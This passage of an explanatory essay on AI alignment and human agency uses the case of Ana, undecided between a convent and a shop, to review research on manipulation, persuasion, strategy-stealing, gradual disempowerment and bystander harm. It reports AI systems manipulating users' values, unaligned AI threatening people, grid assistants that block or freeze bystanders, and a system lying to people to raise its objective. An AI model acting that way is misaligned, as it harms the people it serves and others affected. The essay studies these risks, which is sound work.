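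They think this idea can probably work, but acknowledge that the judge's preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world she is judging. Suppose that in one world Ana talks to several nuns, finds a vocation and gives her money away. An Ana who stayed in the shop might rate this as badly as the reckless trades. Using a separate judge removes the system's reason to manipulate the people it serves, but the judge still has to work out whether Ana found a real vocation or was deceived.

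### The ten-second advertisement

Other people may also try to change what Ana wants. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips and picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He can look back over those five years and notice nothing wrong. If the system judges outcomes by his considered opinion, it will count the advertisement as good for him.

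Honest answers to simple questions don't solve this problem. An honest system could tell the viewer that he had eaten, that he was healthy and that the people around him were real. But it might not be able to explain why one advertisement would change his life, just as it couldn't explain every chance event in his brain. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore look for a defence that works even if neither the viewer nor the system can recognize the manipulation.

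Their defence is to consider all the advertisements he could have watched. In advance, he has no strong preference among them, because he doesn't know how each would affect him. Suppose there are 1,000. After watching any of 999 of them, he would rate a life of making paperclips at −10. After watching the one the marketer picked, he would rate it at 100. The average is (999 × −10 + 100) / 1,000, or about −9.9, so the system should treat the paperclip life as bad for him and keep him from seeing that advertisement.

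The method depends on manipulation being rare unless somebody aims for it. The system has to consider what the marketer could have done as well as what the system itself could do. That is harder if the marketer has a more capable AI. Christiano, Cotra and Xu hope that general reasoning about what such an opponent would try might be enough, but they say this is far from certain. They describe the whole approach as their current best guess and expect many complications in making it precise.

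Averaging gives Ana less protection than it gives the viewer. If her values are indeterminate, half of the equally acceptable weeks might lead to the convent and half to the shop, so neither outcome would look unusual. Someone who wanted her savings for the business could steer her towards a shop week, and this method would not detect it. The method might also reject a change that deserves to count. If one conversation in a thousand would give her a deep insight into her life, the other 999 versions of her might consider the result a mistake.

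Christiano, Cotra and Xu give a related example of how averaging can fail. In it, people are adapted to one kind of air, and breathing slightly different air causes no immediate harm but drives them mad over many years. The system considers many possible atmospheres, and people eventually go mad in most of them. The average therefore favours the opinions of mad people, and sanity looks like an odd result of breathing one particular mixture.

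They respond by treating the average as only a presumption, which the system can set aside for a good reason, such as a situation's close resemblance to the conditions to which people are adapted. The system shouldn't simply trust what would happen by default, since that might include a marketer with a harmful advertisement. When it doesn't know which changes are dangerous, it could shield people from some changes or agree with other AI systems to change things slowly.

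This advice is hard to follow while gathering a lot of influence. Hardly anyone has lived with a tireless assistant that makes them richer every year, so people may be poorly adapted to such a life. A cautious system might have to keep most of Ana's wealth out of her everyday life, or even hide it from her. But she would then have less control over it and know less about what she was deciding.

### How much value people could lose

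Wei Dai estimated that failures of deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano's estimate was lower, at 10 per cent from easy failures and 10 per cent from hard ones. Both estimates include the effects of persuasion. Wei Dai counted people who never recover from a bad idea and people who are persuaded by one and then ask their AI systems to lock it in. Christiano also worried about lock-in, but thought totalitarian governments accounted for only a small part of that risk.

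Both estimates measure lost value, not the probability of failure or the number of people who fail. A loss of 20 per cent could mean a one-in-five chance of losing everything, or a certainty of losing a fifth. The estimates cover manipulation by AI, but also people who talk themselves into mistakes and societies whose standards of reasoning decline without anyone intending it. Wei Dai mentions that cable news and social media may already have had this effect.

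He thought Christiano's figures implied that almost everyone would eventually recover from bad ideas, and asked what would make them do so. They disagree mainly about whether people tend to recover from their mistakes once they are safe.

### Influence in ordinary conversations

Current chatbots provide some evidence about how AI systems influence people who ask them for help. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines someone as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. This definition doesn't depend on freedom or wealth, so a system could make Ana rich and still leave her more disempowered.

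A single conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They had other Claude models grade it, and more than 95 per cent of the grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a person who seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

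The risk was much higher when people discussed their private lives. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did about 5 per cent of those about health. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Most of Ana's questions would belong to the riskier group.

People usually asked for this help. They wanted to know whether a partner was manipulating them or what to say next, and Claude often gave a verdict or a complete script. Signs that someone had done something that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and a typical remark was "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and most of these people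 still held the belief.

The researchers found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements, but they could detect one only if the person recognized the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. The viewer of the paperclip advertisement would never have done so. The researchers' definition also assumes that people have values of their own to depart from, which may not be true of Ana if her values are indeterminate.

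User ratings may make the problem worse. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. A developer who trained a model on these ratings could end up rewarding it for taking decisions away from people, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues identify with final reward. But approval doesn't prove manipulation, since some people may want to hand over certain decisions.

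*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 3,000 simulated requests, using language models to write the requests and grade the answers. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Support for people's agency was low to moderate overall, and more capable models did not consistently do better.

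Two of these behaviours matter most for Ana. To test for value manipulation, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the simulated user an unusual value that conflicted with a benefit such as money. For instance, a user might want to turn down a better-paid job because the new company's name is a palindrome. A model scored well if it accepted this and helped, and badly if it steered the user towards the money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this behaviour. A model that talks people out of strange reasons for giving up money might also discourage a vow of poverty, although its training data probably contains many more arguments for monastic life than for avoiding companies with palindromic names.

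The other behaviour is leaving important decisions to the user. The simulated user asked the model to make a major life decision and promised to act on the answer. In early trials the models always declined, so Sturgeon and colleagues added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. Ana could easily give such reasons after months of changing her mind.

The benchmark tests single replies to simulated people, so it can't establish what a real Ana would do after reading the answers. Its creators also warn against treating it as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximize. Some of the behaviours can conflict. If Ana believed that the order would return her money if she left, correcting her would support her agency, but it might also push her towards the shop.

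Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much 19 language models could change people's opinions on 707 political issues, with almost 77,000 participants in Britain. Training models for persuasion made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A change of opinion about a policy is much smaller than a change in what someone wants from life, and these models were instructed to persuade. Still, the results suggest that a developer can make a model considerably more influential without making it better at guiding people.

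### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have written rules about this kind of influence. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes. Claude should avoid flattery, manipulation, paternalism and moralizing. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy over their welfare.

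OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for how its models should behave, puts more weight on the user's own goals. If a conversation seems to be moving away from the user's broader, long-term goals, the model should briefly point this out, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. The rules also forbid the model from steering people in pursuit of its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts.

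In most conversations, the two documents would lead to similar behaviour. If Ana asked for help with a letter giving all her savings to the order, either model should probably mention that she had wanted the opposite last week, if it knew, and then help her write the letter. The documents differ more when someone has no clear long-term goal. OpenAI's rule then gives the model little to point out, while under Anthropic's document the model should still consider what would help the person flourish. Claude therefore has more reason to slow Ana down, but also more room to act on its own idea of a good life.

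Both documents mainly cover what a model says and does when someone asks it for help. Ana's system would also act between conversations, choosing her investments and perhaps arranging her week. Through these choices, it could make one life feel more natural to her than the other, even if it followed every rule about honest conversation. Ana could guard against this by regularly asking the system for an account of what it had arranged and what else it could have done, and showing the account to both her brother and her confessor.

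## Resources that other people and other AI systems also want

The calculations about waiting assumed that Ana's savings would keep their value until she decided. But her brother wants some of the money for his lease, other families want the same premises, and AI systems may compete for far larger resources, such as land and energy. Many of these rivals already know what they want, so they have no reason to wait for her.

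### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano thinks people can usually wait without losing much, because they can gain influence by the same methods as their rivals. His *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would give them a similar amount of flexible influence.

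The name comes from a proof about board games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the strategy herself as if she were the second player, since an extra mark on the board never hurts her.

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, argued that people could then divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, nothing distinguishes the 100 players, so each can expect 1/100 of the total, and people together can expect 99/100. This holds whatever the best strategy is. Even if a single player ends up with everything, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will be one of the human groups.

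Taylor's theorems cover simplified games and rely on strong conditions, such as what a coalition knows about its rivals' strategies. Christiano admits that he has no clean argument that the assumption holds in the real world, but he considers it plausible enough to use as a default. It is most convincing for gathering resources, because an aligned system can make money exactly as an unaligned one would and pay it into Ana's account.

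Other strategies only work for people whose values are common. If all the shopkeepers in a town bought their supplies from each other, they would all gain, but a convent of twelve nuns would gain little by trading only among themselves. Christiano says that a majority can copy this kind of strategy from a minority, but not the reverse. The assumption therefore applies more to large coalitions than to one person with unusual aims.

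### Strategies that people can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is a failure to solve alignment. If people can build clever AI systems but can't give them the right goals, building one is a good strategy only for someone whose own goals happen to match the AI's.

Even with aligned AI, people are easier to attack than a goal written into a machine. A system that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. It could also leave Ana unharmed and change what she wants, since her system takes its aims from her. Christiano notes that people could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but many would find this too high a price. For Ana it would be especially costly, because talking to nuns and shop owners is how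 she hopes to decide. (Machines have weak points too, since they depend on complicated infrastructure.)

Threats can also give a small group far more than its share. Christiano imagines a world where 99 per cent of the agents want one thing and 1 per cent want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, because it already has more than half to lose. He has no firm view on how serious this is, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

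Some groups may cooperate more easily than others. Two AI systems with precisely stated goals could merge them into a compromise and act as one, while 99 groups of undecided people might not agree on anything. Christiano suggests that people could pool their influence and hold a lottery for control of it. Each of the 99 groups would have one chance in 99 of directing the whole pool, so on average it would keep the share it started with. Before the draw, the groups could agree on how the winner would use the influence, and they could postpone the draw until they had become wiser.

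People also want things besides long-term influence. If an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources invests all of them, while people invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI accounts for 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9 per cent, of the total investment. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority might reverse, for example by taxing savers. Wei Dai found this answer too glib. If people would wish, on reflection, that they had cared more about the long term, they could still lose much of what they value.

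A lasting difference in growth would be much worse. If the AI's resources grew by 30 per cent a year and people's by 20, the AI's share would rise from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent in ten years, 10 per cent in thirty, and half in about 57. People could therefore spend a decade thinking about what they value and lose little of their share, but they would lose much of it if they took a lifetime.

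Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. Twenty-three readers of the forum where the essay appeared recorded how likely they thought this claim was. Only four gave it more than an even chance, and the median answer was 28 per cent. They weren't a representative group, but many people who took an interest in the argument seem to have found the list of exceptions more convincing than the assumption itself.

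Some of the disagreement is about the starting point. Rohin Shah commented that if people had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and weren't fighting each other, he would expect them to keep at least 99 per cent. He was less sure how they would reach that position, because he mostly worries about futures in which people deploy unaligned AI and it gets most of the resources. Christiano adds that a large majority wouldn't have to rely on copying, since it could stop a minority from doing harm.

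### A system that respects its user's mistakes

Wei Dai's main objection is that an aligned system will generally do worse if it respects people's mistakes, especially when unaligned AI systems are ready to exploit them. Suppose Ana tells her system never to borrow money, and a rival family borrows, buys the building that houses the shop and raises the rent. If Ana's system follows her instruction, it will do worse than the rival, and also worse than a system that knew what she ultimately wanted and ignored the instruction. Wei Dai also counts failing to understand a subtle strategy as a mistake, because someone who can't understand a strategy can't ask her system to copy it.

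Christiano replied that people would ask for flexible influence, not a particular plan. Ana wouldn't tell the system how to finance a building, so her dislike of debt wouldn't limit it. He also said the system's judgement of which resources are useful should reflect everything an unaligned AI knows about the matter. It could then use a strategy that Ana had never thought of and couldn't understand.

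This is a good answer if Ana is wrong about how to make money. It is less helpful if she refuses to borrow because a bank once took her father's shop and she never wants to owe anyone money. The refusal is then part of what she means by being safe, and respecting it will leave her with somewhat less influence. To decide whether to respect it, the system has to know why she refuses, which is again a question about her values.

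Christiano also conceded that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this failure probably belonged on his list. Even if a system gathers influence for Ana very efficiently, she can lose all of it if she is free to give it to a worse system.

If Ana can't understand her system's strategy, she has trouble checking that the system is still working for her. Copying a rival's strategy helps her only if the system stays under her direction.

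### Choices that cannot wait

Wei Dai points out that even if people can copy every strategy, they may not get most of what they want, because they may need to act quickly. Suppose Ana's order accepts no new members over forty. If she decides to join at forty-one, her system can give her a fortune to use on the options she still has, but it can't get her into the convent.

Acting first can also be an advantage in itself. Suppose the shop and the building next door are worth $100,000 more together than apart, and the two owners must agree how to divide the gain. If the neighbour's AI system makes a binding promise to accept no less than $80,000, Ana's brother does best to take the remaining $20,000. He could have made the same promise, but if both owners make it, the deal falls through and neither gets anything. Once his neighbour has committed, his own system's skill at making money doesn't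 help him much.

An undecided person like Ana is at a disadvantage when binding promises help secure a resource, because she wants to avoid making them. Her system could make a few on her behalf when a deadline is close, but it would have to estimate which kind of life they should support. The deferral view therefore has to rely on goal inference in these cases, and the system should tell Ana early which of her options will expire.

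### Losing influence when nobody takes it

People could also lose influence without any rival trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people for long. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it.

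Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mainly because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they are paid for their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and workers' share of that output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI systems did most jobs better and more cheaply, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

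Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60, to 1,000 units. If the workers' share falls to 12 per cent, they receive 120 units. This is relative disempowerment, because they are twice as rich as before but direct a much smaller part of the economy. It becomes absolute disempowerment if their share falls to 3 per cent, because they then receive only 30 units and may struggle to afford land and energy that AI systems also use.

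Under the deferral view, people are supposed to be able to direct the future once they have decided what they want. This depends on their share of total resources. A person who received 120 units would be safe and resourced by any ordinary standard, but might still have too small a share.

An AI system that gathers resources may also help some people much less than others. Ana's system can invest her savings, but her niece Clara has none, so Clara's main resource is her future work. If that work is worth little by the time she is thirty, her system will have almost nothing to work with. It can't fix this by copying a rival's strategy, because the employers who no longer need her aren't competing with her for anything.

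Christiano considered a similar danger in 2019, listing institutions that pursue their own aims among the ways his assumption could fail. He thought they were still much weaker than people in the relevant sense, because a company uses most of its influence to earn wages for its staff and dividends for its shareholders. The argument about wages fails if companies no longer need staff, but the argument about dividends holds as long as people own the companies and control how they act. A lot therefore depends on how widely people hold shares and whether they keep real control over the AI managers.

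Supporters of deferral can reply that well-aligned assistants would warn people about all this and help them vote, organize and invest. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Companies that keep close human oversight would lose business to those that don't, and the winners could use their profits to influence public opinion and the law. They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss. They argue from incentives rather than a measured trend, and the long stability of the workers' share is some evidence against them. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at almost every kind of thinking.

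Proposals from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the problem. Heitzig and Potham name gradual disempowerment as one reason to make human power an AI system's explicit aim. But they acknowledge that their system might increase its own power faster than human power, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand well enough to use. Its objective would protect people from absolute disempowerment but not from relative disempowerment. OpenAI's 2026 call for a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become wouldn't solve the problem alone either, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on AI systems doing most jobs more cheaply than people.

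### Assistants that harm bystanders

A helper can accidentally take influence from someone even in a very small world. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a bystander to grids like those Du and colleagues used to test their assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star, and in some grids they have to touch a key first. Both can stand on the star at once and neither one's reward depends on the other's, so they aren't competing. The assistant doesn't know where either of them wants to go, and it is rewarded only for increasing the user's options.

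In one grid, boxes trap the user in a corner, and the assistant can push or pull any box next to it. The assistant learned to push a box into a narrow hallway and leave it there, which freed the user but blocked the bystander's way out. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much as before.

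Two other grids used an assistant with no body, which could move any box from a distance. It harmed the bystander even though it couldn't physically block anyone. In the last grid, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on, though nobody had rewarded it for this directly. Presumably a bystander who can't move is less likely to get in the user's way.

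Yang and colleagues tried four objectives, including empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance-based substitute and the number of places the user could reach. All four harmed the bystander in all four grids. The researchers then moved the keys and stars in the first grid to create 110 variations. The assistant that increased the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with a box.

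The researchers had designed these grids by hand and included a narrow passage that only one figure could use at a time. A later version of the paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, therefore used 400 randomly generated layouts. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 per cent of them, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The most capable assistant produced both extremes, 27 per cent when it increased the user's empowerment and 96 per cent when it worked towards the user's goal. These layouts weren't typical of ordinary life either, because the program always trapped the user and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the bystander had a lot to lose.

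These results don't favour the values-first view over the options view. An assistant that knows exactly what Ana wants can still harm her neighbours if it ignores what they want. A hospital robot that serves one nurse could block a corridor that patients and other staff need, whether or not it understands the nurse's goals.

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which a bystander must end up worse off. They compare the assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. If the assistant closes a passage ten more times than the reference assistant would, and the bystander loses at least 0.3 bits each time, the total loss from those closures is at least 3 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently restores at most 2 bits, the bystander must lose at least 1 bit overall. The result is little more than arithmetic, but it shows what a designer would have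 to measure.

The deferral view creates a version of this problem that the grids don't show. Ana's system might rent the empty premises next door in case she wants a second shop. A baker who was ready to open there next month would then have to look elsewhere, and the premises might stay empty for years, to preserve an option Ana may never use. Other people lose more the longer Ana takes to decide and the more her system reserves for her.

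### Adding up people's power

One obvious remedy is to count the bystander's power as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the two people's combined empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with the original assistant. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a fault, and someone who has paid for an assistant might disagree with her neighbours about whether it is.

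A designer who wants to count everyone's options also has to choose how to combine them. Suppose Ana and the baker can each reach 4 places, and the system does something that lets Ana reach 8 but leaves the baker with 2.

| What the system adds up | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places each person can reach | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | Better |
| Bits of power | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | No change |
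| Heitzig and Potham's scores | −¼ − ¼ = −0.5 | −⅛ − ½ = −0.625 | Worse |

All three rows describe the same event, and no further measurement could show which is right. Adding places counts the ninth place someone can reach as much as the second. Adding bits counts every doubling equally, so Ana's doubling cancels out the baker's halving. Heitzig and Potham give the most weight to people with the least power. A designer has to decide which of these weightings is fair.

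Their formula starts from X, the total inside the logarithm in their measure of one person's power. In this example, X is simply the number of places the person can be sure of reaching. The system then adds up the scores of everyone affected:

total = −Σ X^(−ξ), summed over all people

The exponent ξ is greater than 0 and sets how strongly the system dislikes inequality. Heitzig and Potham use ξ = 1, so each person's score is −1/X. (They also raise the total to a power slightly above 1, which discourages the system from trading people's power now for power later. This doesn't change the ranking in the example.)

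The general form follows from several requirements. The total must stay the same if two people swap their levels of power, and it must rise whenever someone gains power and nobody else loses any. A choice that affects only Ana and the baker must not depend on how powerful Marta is. Finally, the system must prefer a more equal distribution of the same number of bits, which welfare economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle. Adding up bits fails this condition because 2 + 2 and 3 + 1 give the same total.

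With ξ = 1, no gain for Ana could make up for the baker's loss. After the change, the baker's score alone is −0.5, the same as their combined score before it, and Ana's score is always below zero. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 partly to protect a person's last real choice. Going from two options to one lowers a person's score by 0.5, and no single other person who already has two or more options could gain enough to outweigh that.

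Small gains to many people could still outweigh this loss, however. If a person with 10 options gets 20, his score rises from −0.1 to −0.05. Eleven such people would gain 0.55 points in total, more than the 0.5 points someone loses when her last choice is taken away. With ξ = 2, it would take more than 100 people, and with ξ = 3, more than 1,000. The formula heavily penalizes taking away someone's last choice, but it doesn't give her a right that holds however many other people would gain. Designers who wanted such a right would have to add it as a separate rule.

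Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, sharing resources equally usually gives the best total, but not always. Suppose a system has 40,000 dollars to divide between Ana's brother and the baker, who each have 2 options now and would each have 4 with a lease that costs the full 40,000. Splitting the money would leave the total at −1, while giving it all to one of them would raise it to −0.75. The total is the same whichever of them gets it, so the system could toss a coin.

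The system might also use questionable means to increase the total. Heitzig and Potham recognize that it might give people false beliefs about each other if that made them more successful. For example, it could tell the brother and the baker that each was about to offer a compromise, to get both to offer one. The two might end up with more options, but they would have agreed because of a lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the system when people's expectations of each other are wrong.

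So far these are mostly predictions from the formula. Heitzig and Potham tested their method in a small grid with one robot and one person. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way. With only one person, the experiment couldn't test how the method shares power between people. Heitzig and Potham call for trials in large environments with real people, and note that disputes could arise over who counts as a person in the sum.

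### People who would use their power to harm others

A fair distribution of power can still be unsafe. Suppose a man asks his AI system for his former wife's new address. It would give him new options, and she may lose nothing if he visits peacefully, but if he uses it to threaten her, she may become too frightened to go out.

Heitzig and Potham's formula can account for this danger because it counts the woman's power too. Suppose the address takes the man from 4 options to 8 and raises his score by 0.125. If he uses it to harm her, she goes from 4 options to 1 and her score falls by 0.75. The system would then give him the address unless the chance of harm was above one in six (0.125 / 0.75). Most people would refuse at a much lower risk. The formula also leaves out her fear and pain, except where they reduce what she can do.

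The system would probably misjudge the risk as well, because it doesn't guess which goal a person has. If the man had sent his former wife threats last week, they would be the most important evidence, but the system would give him the same answer it would give a harmless stranger unless the threats changed its model of his habits.

Deferral has a similar weakness, because money and influence that could serve almost any purpose could also serve a cruel one. The symmetry argument treats all human groups alike, including those that would use their share to persecute others. Christiano points out that a majority can stop a minority. That offers some protection, but only if the majority notices in time and the minority can't make a threat that nobody dares to test.

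An assistant that follows norms would refuse to help with the harm itself, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. This works best when someone asks for something plainly harmful. It is harder to apply when the assistant has spent thirty years carefully investing for a person who hasn't yet decided what the money is for. If he then decides to ruin his neighbours, the assistant has already acquired the means for him, and under the deferral view it should hand them over.

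The system could ask more questions as the possible harm grows. If the man's new options let him do the same damage to 100 people, Heitzig and Potham's formula would lower the acceptable risk from one in six to one in 600. Ana could then withdraw her 200,000 dollars without explaining herself, as she could at a bank. Someone who asked for control of a city's water supply would have to show what he wanted it for, and his system would have to form a view of his values before helping him.
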